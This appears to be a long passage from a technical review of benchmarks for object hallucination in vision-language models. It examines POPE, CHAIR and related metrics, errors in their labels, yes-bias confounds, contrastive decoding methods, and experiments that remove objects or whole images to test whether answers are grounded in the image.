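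Yin and colleagues applied this rule alone to LLaVA-1.5-7B with sampling on GQA questions. It produced 1.3 of VCD's 1.4 points of improvement on the popular split and 1.2 of 1.3 on the adversarial split, but only 1.6 of 2.8 on the random split. Their statement that the rule explains nearly all the gains holds for two of these three splits.

The choice of baseline matters for the original results too. *BTS* points out that the VCD researchers compared their method with sampling. Sampling had accuracies of 83.3%, 81.9% and 79.0% on the random, popular and adversarial splits, and VCD raised these to 87.7%, 85.4% and 80.9%. In the *BTS* experiments, greedy decoding without any contrastive method reached 88.2%, 86.3% and 83.6%.

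A follow-up by Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examined the correction for each question. VCD moved LLaVA-1.5-7B towards "yes" on 96.5% of the questions where it had wrongly affirmed an absent object. Bendre and colleagues then replaced the correction with one constant for all 9,000 questions, which moves the threshold but carries no information about any image. The best constant gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.9% for SID, the best of the three contrastive methods. They chose that constant on the test questions, which gave it an advantage. For a fairer comparison, they replaced each method's corrections with the average of those corrections. This raised VCD's accuracy from 85.0% to 86.5% and SID's from 85.9% to 86.4%, and lowered ICD's by 0.1 points.

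### How developers of these methods have responded

The developers of VCD, ICD and SID do not seem to have published a direct reply, but papers on newer methods respond to parts of the criticism. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) repeats its tests with greedy decoding and reports that its method still improves both POPE and CHAIR scores. This answers the objection about sampling but not the one about the yes rate. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports the imbalance between "yes" and "no" answers alongside accuracy, and its method improves both. A better balance is weak evidence of better recognition, though, because moving the threshold can also produce it. *Lost in Contrast* (2026), which proposes a modified contrastive method, accepts the findings of Yin and colleagues and adds that the subtraction can turn a justified refusal into a wrong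 answer when the instructions allow a model to decline to answer.

The best evidence that some contrastive methods do improve recognition comes from *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reported hit and false-alarm rates separately. The *d′* values below are calculated from those rates.

| Method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% | 2.05 |
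| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% | 1.99 |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 2.13 |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% | 2.08 |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% | 2.18 |

AvisC, which contrasts the model with a version that depends on selected parts of the image, raised the hit rate and lowered the false-alarm rate, which a change of threshold alone cannot do. SID still has higher accuracy than AvisC, but Chen and colleagues attribute SID's result to a bias towards "yes" because both of its rates rose. SID's *d′* also rose slightly, so a shift of the threshold may not fully explain its result. All these differences in *d′* are small.

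### A yes bias from the scoring program

POPE does not have to interpret captions, but a program still has to read each answer, and how it does so can change the yes rate. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found a program that compares the model's scores for two vocabulary entries, lowercase "yes" and "no". A model's vocabulary contains several versions of each word, with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. Across 9,000 questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B always produced the capitalised versions with a preceding space, never the two that the program compares.

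On the adversarial split, the program read 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes". This misreading raised the apparent yes rate from 45% to 76% and lowered F1 from 82.2 to 76.1. The 6.1-point drop is larger than the improvement on this split reported in five of the six papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed. None of the six papers explains how the answers were read. Their baselines for this model range from 73.5 to 82.1, but other differences in setup could also account for that range, and Jayakumar and Thilak do not claim that any of the papers used the faulty comparison.

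### Is POPE saturated?

The random split leaves little room to measure progress. In Neuhaus and Hein's tests, the four best models had F1 scores between 94.3 and 94.7, and false-alarm rates across all 17 models ranged from 0.7% to 7.1%. At such low rates, even a few wrong labels can change the result. The adversarial split still produces more errors, with false-alarm rates from 4% to 34%, but F1 scores range only from 83.5 to 88.3. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding harder benchmarks such as DASH-B, which has the same format as POPE but more difficult questions about absent objects.

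Published POPE scores for the leading commercial models of 2026 are hard to find. The October 2026 audit by Jayakumar and Thilak covers five open models from 2023 and 2024, with F1 scores between 80 and 92 when the scoring program reads the answers correctly. The newest, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 86.7 on the random split and 84.6 on the adversarial split. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B scored slightly higher on the random split (87.1) but lower on the adversarial split (82.2).

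## Errors in the labels that decide what counts as absent

POPE treats an object as absent when COCO has no label for it, and CHAIR does the same unless one of the human captions mentions the object. Some apparent hallucinations may therefore be labelling errors.

A label can be wrong in two directions, and each direction can both create an apparent error and hide a real one:

| | The model says the object is there | The model says it is not there |
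|---|---|---|
| COCO lists a laptop, but the photograph shows only a mouse and keyboard | A real error counts as correct | A correct answer counts as a miss |
| COCO lists no person, but someone stands behind glass | A correct answer counts as a hallucination | A real oversight counts as correct |

Other labels are too vague to be right or wrong. COCO has separate categories for bears and teddy bears, and whether a photograph of a teddy bear contains a bear depends on what the person asking means. The "tv" category includes computer monitors, which misled THRONE's readers. On POPE, this means a model can lose a point for answering that there is no TV in an image that shows only a monitor.

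### RePOPE

Neuhaus and Hein measured these errors by having two people re-label all 500 POPE images. The labellers agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question.

| POPE's original label | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (the same questions in every split) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random split | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular split | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
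| "No", adversarial split | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", all splits | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels were given to a similar or related object, such as parsley labelled as broccoli or a kite over someone's shoulder labelled as an umbrella. The wrong "no" labels were mostly for objects that are hard to see, including a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw and chairs behind a tennis player. Wrong "no" labels are rarer on the random split because the other two splits use common or related objects, which are more likely to be in the image.

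Neuhaus and Hein then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. The table shows six of these models, with error counts averaged over the three splits.

| Model | F1, original | F1, corrected | Rank, original | Rank, corrected | False alarms, original / corrected | Misses, original / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 | 91.3 | 1 | 10 | 217 / 215 | 98 / 12 |
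| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 | 94.2 | 3 | 1 | 86 / 84 | 206 / 56 |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 89.4 | 90.6 | 5 | 15 | 224 / 223 | 110 / 21 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 88.8 | 88.2 | 11 | 17 | 311 / 319 | 61 / 3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 | 94.1 | 12 | 2 | 64 / 60 | 254 / 78 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 | 92.9 | 14 | 4 | 40 / 44 | 305 / 117 |

The paper describes the change in ranking but gives no rank correlation. A calculation made here from its two tables of mean F1 scores fills the gap. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the squared differences for the 17 models add up to 812, and Spearman's coefficient is

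*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 812) / (17 × 288) ≈ 0.00*

The original ranking therefore does not predict the corrected one. The same calculation gives 0.28 for the random split, 0.14 for the popular split and 0.70 for the adversarial split.

### Why the ranking changed

Wrong "yes" labels reward models that tend to answer "yes". About 346 of POPE's 1,500 "yes" labels were wrong or ambiguous. The published counts imply that InternVL2.5-26B-MPO answered "yes" to about 286 of those questions and PaliGemma2-3B to about 140, and POPE scored all of those answers as correct. Of the 139 objects that the labellers found to be absent, InternVL wrongly answered "yes" for at least 70 and PaliGemma for at most 29.

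The correction therefore removed most of the apparent misses by models that answered "yes" less often, but it left in place the false alarms by models that answered "yes" more often. PaliGemma's total errors fell by more than half, and InternVL's by only 14%. The five models that answered "yes" most often on the original benchmark each dropped six to ten places, while the six that did so least often all rose.

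A shift of this kind can rearrange the whole list because the original F1 scores were so close. They span only 4.4 points, and the top twelve models are within 1.4 points of each other. Precision and recall vary much more between models, and their rankings barely changed when the labels were corrected (correlations of 0.99 and 0.97). The models with the highest precision tend to have the lowest recall, so the two largely cancel out in F1, leaving differences small enough for the label errors to reverse.

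Part of the change in ranking comes from an imbalance in the corrected benchmark, which has on average 1,180 questions about present objects and 1,549 about absent ones. Neuhaus and Hein warn about the effect of this imbalance on accuracy, but it also gives false alarms more weight in F1. If the two kinds of question are again weighted equally, the correlation with the original ranking is about 0.3 rather than zero. This is still weak, but it shows that the zero correlation overstates how much the corrections themselves changed the ranking.

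Wrong labels can also distort comparisons of *d′*, which measures sensitivity separately from a model's tendency to say "yes". With the original labels, PaliGemma2-3B clearly leads InternVL2.5-26B-MPO on the adversarial split, 2.55 to 2.16. Correcting the labels changes these values to 3.04 and 3.30, and the difference is within chance variation because InternVL's estimate depends on only three misses.

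### How many apparent errors disappear

*SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) used the corrected labels to check individual answers. In its system, a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, first answers from the whole image and can request to zoom in on part of it. The system accepts the answer immediately if the model's confidence is at least 98% and it does not request a zoom. On POPE, 3,899 answers met these conditions, and 234 of them were wrong according to the original labels. Under RePOPE's corrected labels, 137 of those 234 were right, 41 were answers to questions that RePOPE had removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong.

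The share of errors that disappear would probably be smaller for an ordinary set of answers. These answers were confident, and 3,491 of the 3,899 were "no", which a wrong "yes" label turns into an error. The three splits also share their questions about present objects, so one faulty label can account for up to three of the 234 errors.

When Ding and Zhang regraded four systems with corrected labels, their full system was still the most accurate, and its lead over an earlier system, SpecEyes, grew slightly on the adversarial split. The correction had a larger effect on the score that their system uses to predict which answers are wrong. The probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one rose from about 80% to about 89%. Wrong labels can therefore make a method for detecting hallucinations look much worse than it is.

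Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, looked for wrong labels without re-labelling every image. From POPE's 9,000 questions, they selected 340 on which at least 27 of 30 models contradicted the label. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 judge the images without seeing the labels or the models' answers. It judged 296 of the 340 labels wrong. A person checked eight of these and agreed with all eight judgments.

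The estimate that 8.5% of all POPE labels are wrong is less certain, because it assumes that the unchecked questions have the same error rate as a random sample of 92 labels, in which Claude found 5 errors. Because the sample is so small, the overall rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. RePOPE's figures average 5.5% wrong and 9% ambiguous.

### What the same errors do to CHAIR

In CHAIR, a human caption can make up for a missing label. If one of an image's five captions mentions a woman behind a window, CHAIR does not count a model's mention of her as a hallucination, even if the labels omit her. Captions help most with prominent objects and with differences in naming, such as the one over coffee tables that led Rohrbach and colleagues to include captions. They help less with small background objects, which caption writers often leave out too.

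CHAIR accepts an object if either the COCO labels or the human captions list it, so the captions cannot correct a label for an object that isn't in the image. If the labels wrongly include a laptop, CHAIR will not count a model's mention of one as a hallucination. The opposite error can occur when a model calls a teddy bear "a bear", because CHAIR treats the word as the animal and counts a hallucination unless the labels or a human caption also mention a bear.

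As models improve, missing labels account for a larger share of the hallucinations CHAIR flags. Suppose a model mentions 1,000 objects on the list, 50 of which are not in the image, and the reference set lacks 2% of the objects that are. CHAIR flags the 50 absent objects and 19 real ones, so 28% of its flags are false. If a better model mentions only 10 absent objects, CHAIR also flags about 20 real ones, and two thirds of its flags are false. In Wang and Lai's check of Qwen3-VL-8B, label problems may explain up to about 100 of the 440 official hallucinations.

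*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) found that CHAIR and a variant that adds a GPT model are both "significantly noisy". It concluded that better scores depended partly on which kinds of hallucination the benchmark could detect. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* dropped "orange" from its main analysis to reduce noise in CHAIR's labels, and reported that its comparison of detection methods holds up despite the noise that remains.

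No one seems to have published corrected labels for CHAIR, as RePOPE did for POPE. RePOPE's labels would not be enough, since they cover only the few objects in POPE's questions about each image. The closest substitute comes from Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. They re-annotated 5,000 COCO validation images for all 80 categories, with at least 11 people voting on each object. The number of labelled objects rose by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Experts who searched 600 of the images found that the original labels had missed 13.1% of the objects and the new labels had missed 6.1%.

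These figures overstate the problem for CHAIR, which uses the labels only to determine whether an image contains at least one object of a category. The number of labelled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039, largely because the original annotators had labelled only some of the pieces in a pile. If an image has one labelled carrot, labelling the others doesn't change its CHAIR score. Many of the other missing objects are tiny. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the voters largely agreed reduces the number of missing labels from 16,219 to 2,685.

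It is also unclear whether better labels would change CHAIR's ranking of models. Penquitt and colleagues tested six object detectors on the old and new COCO labels, and only two neighbouring pairs swapped places. But those detectors' scores span 28 points, compared with 4.4 for the models in RePOPE, so their order was less likely to change. Chen and colleagues deleted 10% or 20% of the object labels in 200 COCO images, rebuilt their benchmark from the rest, and got the same ranking of contrastive decoding methods. But deleting labels imitates only missing labels, and the largest shifts in POPE came from objects that COCO had labelled wrongly.

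### Who should settle the ambiguous cases

COCO's rules cannot settle these cases. Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit labelling policy for the dataset and had to write one after studying its inconsistent labels. *ObjectLab* (2023) shows a photograph of toy figurines in which annotators labelled the toy airplane, boat and dog but not the toy people. *TIDE* (2020) lists action figures and reflections among the ambiguous cases found in a manual check of detectors' mistakes.

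The name of a category can also affect how annotators label objects. In the re-annotation by Penquitt and colleagues, the number of COCO objects labelled "tv" fell by 40%, from 288 to 172. In the Pascal VOC dataset, where the category is called "tv monitor", it fell by only 3%. The paper does not report how many of the rejected COCO objects were computer monitors, but the contrast suggests that many people do not call a monitor a TV.

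A majority vote would settle most cases, and the share of votes could give a model partial credit for a debatable answer. But people also tend to say yes. For COCO's kitchen objects, showing annotators a suggested category raised its share of the votes by almost 17 percentage points, and a statistical correction removed only a little more than half of this effect. An AI judge is cheaper but may make the same mistakes as the models it judges.

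RePOPE leaves out ambiguous questions, which suits a hallucination benchmark better. A model that calls a teddy bear a bear has seen the toy, so its answer reflects how it uses the word more than whether it is grounded in the image. Models trained on COCO may also have learned the dataset's conventions, which would give them an advantage unrelated to grounding. However, excluding ambiguous questions removes many difficult ones, including about 207 of POPE's 1,500 questions on present objects.

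Benchmark designers can avoid some of this loss by choosing clearer objects. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) required each present object to be unmistakable and each absent object to belong to a category that excludes the present one. An audit of a sample confirmed nearly all the labels it checked. Where the distinction matters in practice, the model's users should define it in the question. For example, a company counting its office screens can ask about "a television or computer monitor", and a model that answers "no" when the image shows a monitor has then made a real mistake.

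## Whether a good score requires using the image

Even with perfect labels, CHAIR and POPE could not distinguish a model that recognises a sink from one that guesses it is there from the rest of the kitchen or the wording of the question. Saying that an answer is grounded in the image is a claim about what caused it, so testing it requires an experiment in which a researcher changes the image, keeps the question the same and checks whether the answer changes. The researcher can remove the whole image to test whether the model needs a picture at all, or remove only the sink to test whether the answer depends on it.

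### Guessing from the question alone

A program that never receives an image could beat chance on POPE. The random split draws absent objects evenly from all the categories an image lacks, as Neuhaus and Hein describe, but takes present objects from the image's labels. The answer therefore tends to be "yes" for common categories and "no" for rare ones.

Suppose every image contains *m* of the 80 categories, and category *k* appears in a share *pₖ* of the images. POPE asks about three present and three absent objects per image, so the chance that an image comes with a question about *k* is

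*3pₖ / m* with *k* present, and *3(1 − pₖ) / (80 − m)* with *k* absent.

The first is larger when *pₖ* is above *m*/80, the average frequency of a category. The best guess without an image is therefore "yes" for every category that is more common than average.

For example, suppose each image contains five categories, 20 common categories each appear in 19% of images, and the other 60 each appear in 2%. The guesser would have a hit rate of 76%, a false-alarm rate of 22% and an accuracy of 77%, about what MiniGPT-4 achieved with the images in 2023. These frequencies are invented, but COCO's real categories also vary greatly in frequency.

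In the popular split, an object's frequency also predicts the answer, but in the opposite direction. The absent objects always come from the few most frequent categories, so the answer to a question about a rare category is almost certainly "yes". With the same invented frequencies, and if objects occurred independently, a guesser that said "no" to the top five categories and "yes" to the rest would be right about 90% of the time. A model could learn this rule only from questions built the same way. Nobody seems to have published either guesser's score on POPE.

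### What models do without the image

Real models do not seem to guess this way when they have no image. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models in *Seeing without Looking*. The models' POPE accuracy was 94% to 98% with the image. Without it, six scored 50% or 51% and the seventh scored 57%. LLaVA-1.5-7B's 94% with the image is well above the 87% to 88% it reached on the random split in other tests, so these questions may have been easier.

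A good score on POPE depends more on using the image than a good score on many other benchmarks does. *MMGist* (2026) gave five models only the text of the questions in MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge, and reports that 51.2% were solvable that way. *MIRAGE* (2026) divides a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and this ratio was above one half for every model and benchmark it tested. However, the ratio doesn't correct for lucky guesses. A model with 96% accuracy on POPE that guessed yes or no at random without the images would score 0.52. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports a stronger dependence on images, with six open models losing 34 to 61 percentage points on ordinary benchmark questions when the images were removed.

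Chance accuracy without an image has limited meaning, because any constant answer scores 50% on POPE. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a third option, six of the seven models never chose it without an image, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. Models may also behave differently without an image than with one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, but treats a match only as a proxy for ignoring the image. A model that answers "yes" both times may have guessed when it had no image and seen the object when it did.

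Hiding part of the image is a milder test. With three quarters of the image area blacked out, the seven models answered 76% to 81% of the POPE questions correctly. Lan and colleagues consider this drop too small given how much of the image was hidden. But accuracy need not fall in proportion to the hidden area, since a person can recognise a bus from a quarter of it. The result shows that POPE rarely requires the whole image, but it doesn't show which part a model used.

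### Comparing errors with an image model and a language model

Rohrbach and colleagues studied the question in 2018 without changing any images. They used two scores to compare captioning programs' mistakes with the predictions of an image classifier and a language model.

For *image consistency*, they trained a classifier to predict COCO objects from the same visual features the captioning programs used. The score is the average probability the classifier gives to the hallucinated objects. For *language consistency*, they trained a language model on COCO captions and had it rank the possible next words. The score is 1/*R*, where *R* is the rank of the word the captioning program chose, again averaged over objects. In the caption about broccoli and a fork, "fork" ranked first and scored 1, while "spoon" ranked second and would have scored 1/2.

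Rohrbach and colleagues compared five versions of one model, TopDown, whose CHAIR-i ranged from 7.5% to 18.2%, and found that versions that hallucinated more made mistakes more like a language model's. When they trained one version, its early errors resembled the language model's and its later errors resembled the image classifier's. They concluded that models first learn to write fluently and only then to use the image.

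In a second test, Rohrbach and colleagues used a split of COCO in which the pairs of objects in the test captions never appear together in the training captions. The share of TopDown's captions with a hallucination rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. Image consistency was lower than for the same versions on the ordinary split, and language consistency was similar for all five versions. They suggest that this is because the combinations of objects were new and all the versions had a strong language bias.

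These results support a link between CHAIR and grounding, but only indirectly. Five versions of one program are a small sample, and a resemblance between errors does not establish their cause. The image classifier can also learn which objects usually appear together. If it predicts a dining table whenever it detects food, an invented table will have high image consistency even though no table is visible. Both scores also measure only mistakes, so they cannot show whether a correctly mentioned fork came from the image.

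### Removing one object

Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *BEAF*, ran the experiment the fork example calls for. They took the 500 COCO images used in POPE and made 1,727 edited copies, each with one kind of object removed. A program filled in the gap, and people corrected or discarded poor results, because a leftover shadow or a cat's tail would reveal what had been there. The researchers then asked each model whether the object was in the original image and whether it was in the edited one.

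The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers about the removed objects. "Right both times" means "yes" before the removal and "no" after it. The last column gives the CHAIR-i score of the same models' descriptions of the images in the dataset.

| Model | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Drop | Right both times | CHAIR-i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra-7B | 83.9 | 31.6 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 23.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 84.8 | 51.9 | 32.9 | 33.5 | 21.0 |
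| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.9 | 61.4 | 32.5 | 32.6 | 22.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 96.7 | 72.1 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 96.4 | 72.2 | 24.2 | 24.3 | 21.6 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 95.5 | 84.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 28.1 |

The drop in "yes" answers after an object is removed measures how much its presence affects the answer. InstructBLIP-13B recognised 95.5% of the objects before they were removed, a rate that would look excellent on POPE, but it still affirmed 84.7% of them afterwards. Editing an image can also change answers about objects that remain in it. Moon and colleagues found that these answers switched between right and wrong in 5% to 7% of cases, so InstructBLIP-13B's drop of 10.8 points is not much larger than this background noise.

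CHAIR was an unreliable guide to these results. Shikra, which was trained to locate objects, had by far the largest drop but only the fourth-best CHAIR-i. Ranking the six models in the table from best to worst on CHAIR-i and on the share of objects judged correctly both times gives a rank correlation of about 0.43. This estimate is very imprecise with so few models, but it gives little support to the idea that CHAIR orders models by grounding. Free descriptions can fail the same test. In one example, every model mentioned people in the background and still mentioned them after they had been removed.

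Lan and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and three kinds of edit, using POPE questions about objects present in the original images. They blacked out the object along its outline, covered it with a black rectangle, or used Google's Gemini 3 to replace it with something unrelated. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
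|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |

Lan and colleagues take the high rates in the "outline" column as a sign that the surrounding scene is enough for a "yes". This column is weak evidence because a black shape with a giraffe's outline still looks like a giraffe. A rectangle hides the shape, but the object is still behind it, and a reasonable person might guess what it is. Qwen3-VL-8B said "yes" to 84% of the objects behind rectangles but to only 34% of those that had been replaced, so its answers depended on what was in the object's place.

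Replacement is the fairest of the three tests. It lowered the yes rate by 34 to 66 points, so the object strongly affects the answers of all six models. But the models still answered yes for between a quarter and two thirds of the replaced objects. Some of those answers could be right, for example if a second chair remained in the picture. Moon and colleagues edited their images differently and obtained almost the same rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 61% against 63%, which makes the result for that model easier to trust.

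### Scoring images in pairs

Several benchmarks build this comparison into the score by giving credit only when a model answers both members of a pair correctly. HallusionBench, for example, has separate scores for single questions, for all questions about one figure, and for pairs of questions, as *ESC* (2026) explains. It also asks some questions without an image, and in those cases accepts "uncertain" as a correct answer.

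A pair score is lower than ordinary accuracy partly because of arithmetic. Let *A* be the accuracy over all single answers and *b* the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong. Then

*pair accuracy = 2A − 1 + b*

If the correct answer differs between the two images, a model that always says "yes" has an ordinary accuracy of 50% and a pair accuracy of 0%. Answering by coin toss gives an expected ordinary accuracy of 50% and pair accuracy of 25%. If a model is right 80% of the time and never gets both images wrong, its pair accuracy is 60%.

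He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, applied pair scoring to 16 models with their benchmark CoSimUE. They used an image generator to add likely objects or make small random changes to 500 COCO images. People screened the results and kept 502 edited images. Each pair has a question whose correct answer differs between the original and the edited image.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Pair accuracy | "Yes" answers |
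|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 92.5 | 85.4 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 72.7 | 55 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 82.6 | 65.6 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.9 | 60.2 | 58 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 65.1 | 31.2 | 84 |
| InstructBLIP | 63.2 | 29.1 | 70 |

Across all 16 models, pair accuracy was 7 to 34 points below ordinary accuracy. For GPT-5, the formula gives a minimum pair accuracy of 71.3%, so its single answers account for nearly the whole drop. The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. The edited images therefore seem to matter more than the stricter scoring rule, because they already lower the ordinary accuracy of a model that relies on the scene. He and colleagues do not report accuracy on the original photographs separately, so we cannot tell whether those photographs alone would have produced the same ranking.

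Pairing can also use several statements about one image. Mousi and colleagues discarded every question that two language models could both answer correctly without the picture. On the remaining questions, Gemma-3-27B, tested in Modern Standard Arabic, accepted 93% of the true statements and had an F1 of 0.86, but in 30% of the cases where it accepted the true statement, it also accepted at least one false alternative. So a question can require the image but not a good understanding of it.

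### Errors that come from the image

A wrong answer does not prove that a model ignored the image. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web, for pictures that make a model affirm an absent object. For each of 380 objects, the search has three steps:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. In a second version of the method, an image generator turns each description into a picture and adjusts it until the model under test says "yes" while a separate object detector finds nothing.
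2. The program retrieves the 20 most similar real images for each description or picture. It keeps those that fool the model and in which the detector does not find the object.
3. It retrieves 50 more images similar to each of these, to check whether the error repeats, and sorts the successful ones into groups.

For three models, this produced more than 19,000 groups containing 950,000 images in total. Some of the mistakes come from familiar associations. For example, Google's PaliGemma answered that a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, was present in pictures of bare mountainsides. Other mistakes are stranger, such as answering that there was a leopard in pictures of beads. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned about "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern, although the beads in these pictures didn't have one.

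Both mistakes depend on the image, since the model outputs "yes" for a particular kind of picture. With the mountainside, it relies on the wrong part of the scene, like a model that infers a fork from a plate. With the beads, it might be misidentifying what is there. DASH finds both kinds of error but cannot distinguish them.

Most of the errors are real. In a manual check of PaliGemma's results, 5.2% of the images did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. When Augustin and colleagues checked PaliGemma's 137 apparent false alarms on POPE in the same way, they found that 25.5% of the images contained the object and 22.6% were ambiguous.

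They then built a benchmark, DASH-B, from images in which two further models had wrongly reported objects, and had two people verify that the objects were absent. Four models not involved in choosing the images correctly answered "no" to between 41% and 77% of these questions, compared with 93% to 97% of POPE's questions about absent objects. Because DASH-B contains only images selected for being misleading, its error rates are weak evidence of how often models err on ordinary photographs. But they show that a model can reject nearly all of POPE's absent objects and still make systematic mistakes.

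Measurements inside a model also show that it can make errors while using the image. When a vision-language model chooses the next word, it gives each part of its input a weight, called attention. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. It wrongly said "yes", and its attention to the image was highest at the stage of processing that produced this answer. Across a larger set of wrong answers, the model favored the correct answer in only 7.7% of cases at the stage with the most attention to the image. High attention is therefore poor evidence of grounding, although attention weights do not directly measure how much the image influences an answer.

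### Are many right answers enough?

The models' accuracy falls from about 96% to 50% when the image is removed, which shows that their success depends on the image. To that extent, a defender of POPE could rightly reply that nobody answers thousands of questions about varied photographs correctly by luck.

A good score does not show that the answers depend on the object, because certain objects tend to appear in certain scenes. Suppose half of the photographs in a set show kitchens, and 90% of the kitchens and 5% of the other rooms have a sink. A model that says "yes" to every kitchen and "no" to every other room is right 92.5% of the time. A million more such photographs would make this figure more precise without revealing that the model answers by the type of room. If someone edited the sink out of each photograph that had one, the model would give the same answer before and after each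 edit, so its pair accuracy would be 0%.

Variety helps when it separates the object from its usual surroundings, for example by including kitchens without sinks. POPE's adversarial split partly does this, with questions about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the image. The most cautious models in Neuhaus and Hein's tests wrongly answered yes for only about 4% of those objects, which would be hard to achieve from typical combinations alone. The reply is therefore stronger for a low false-alarm rate on that split than for a high score on the random split. But the adversarial split has only 80 categories, and its questions about present objects use ordinary scenes in which the object may be easy to guess.

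A small training experiment by Augustin and colleagues shows how this limit can mislead a developer. They trained PaliGemma further on misleading images found by DASH and on images that did contain the objects. Its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0% on DASH-B, whose images they had kept out of the training set, but fell slightly on POPE, from 87.2% to 86.4%. A developer who looked only at POPE would have rejected the change.

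## Agreement between metrics and with human judgments

The training experiment by Augustin and colleagues made PaliGemma better on DASH-B and slightly worse on POPE, although both benchmarks use questions about whether an object is in an image. Two such tests should normally agree, and their agreement, called convergent evidence, counts for more when their methods differ. The table pairs each of two traits with each of two methods, following Campbell and Fiske.

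| | Yes-or-no questions | Open descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing objects | POPE | CHAIR, THRONE |
| Getting colours wrong | Questions such as "Is the sofa red?" | A check of every colour in a description |

If the tests work, scores in the same row, which measure one trait in two ways, should agree more than scores in the same column, which measure two traits in the same way. POPE and the caption metrics are in the same row, so they should agree. A high correlation in the left column could come from a tendency to answer yes, which affects both tests.

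### THRONE against POPE

Kaul and colleagues made this comparison with 11 models, all built on language models of about 7 billion parameters. They ranked the models once by the objects in their descriptions, using THRONE, and once by their answers to POPE's questions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.2. It was 0.4 when they used POPE-C, whose questions cover all 80 categories.

Eleven models are too few to fix such a number precisely. A common approximation transforms the correlation with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which gives it a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models:

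*atanh(0.2) ± 1.96/√8 ≈ 0.20 ± 0.69*

Transforming the two limits back gives a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.7. The interval for the correlation of 0.4 with POPE-C is about −0.3 to 0.8. The data therefore rule out near-perfect agreement but not fairly strong agreement. Both coefficients are positive, so the data also give little support to the claim that the two kinds of hallucination are "often anti-correlated".

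The low figure is still surprising, because both benchmarks share the COCO labels and any errors in them. Kaul and colleagues also rescored the descriptions using POPE's way of selecting images and categories. The rank correlation between those scores and the full THRONE scores, calculated from their table, is about 0.8. The choice of images and categories therefore explains only part of the disagreement, and most of it must come from the difference between describing and answering, or from how each benchmark combines errors into a score.

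In the comparison's three pairs of an older and a newer model, the newer model generally scored higher on POPE but lower on THRONE. THRONE's main score, shown below, is an F-score that favours precision, and higher is better. Objects365 is a second image dataset with more categories than COCO.

| Older and newer model | THRONE on COCO | THRONE on Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 and v2.1 | 68.7 → 68.1 | 42.8 → 42.8 |
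| MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 | 75.5 → 75.2 | 44.9 → 46.8 |
| LLaVA-1.3 and LLaVA-1.5 | 76.5 → 66.8 | 45.9 → 48.4 |

Two of the three declines on COCO are smaller than one point, and none of the three appears on Objects365. The main evidence for the claim that newer models describe images less faithfully is LLaVA's results on COCO.

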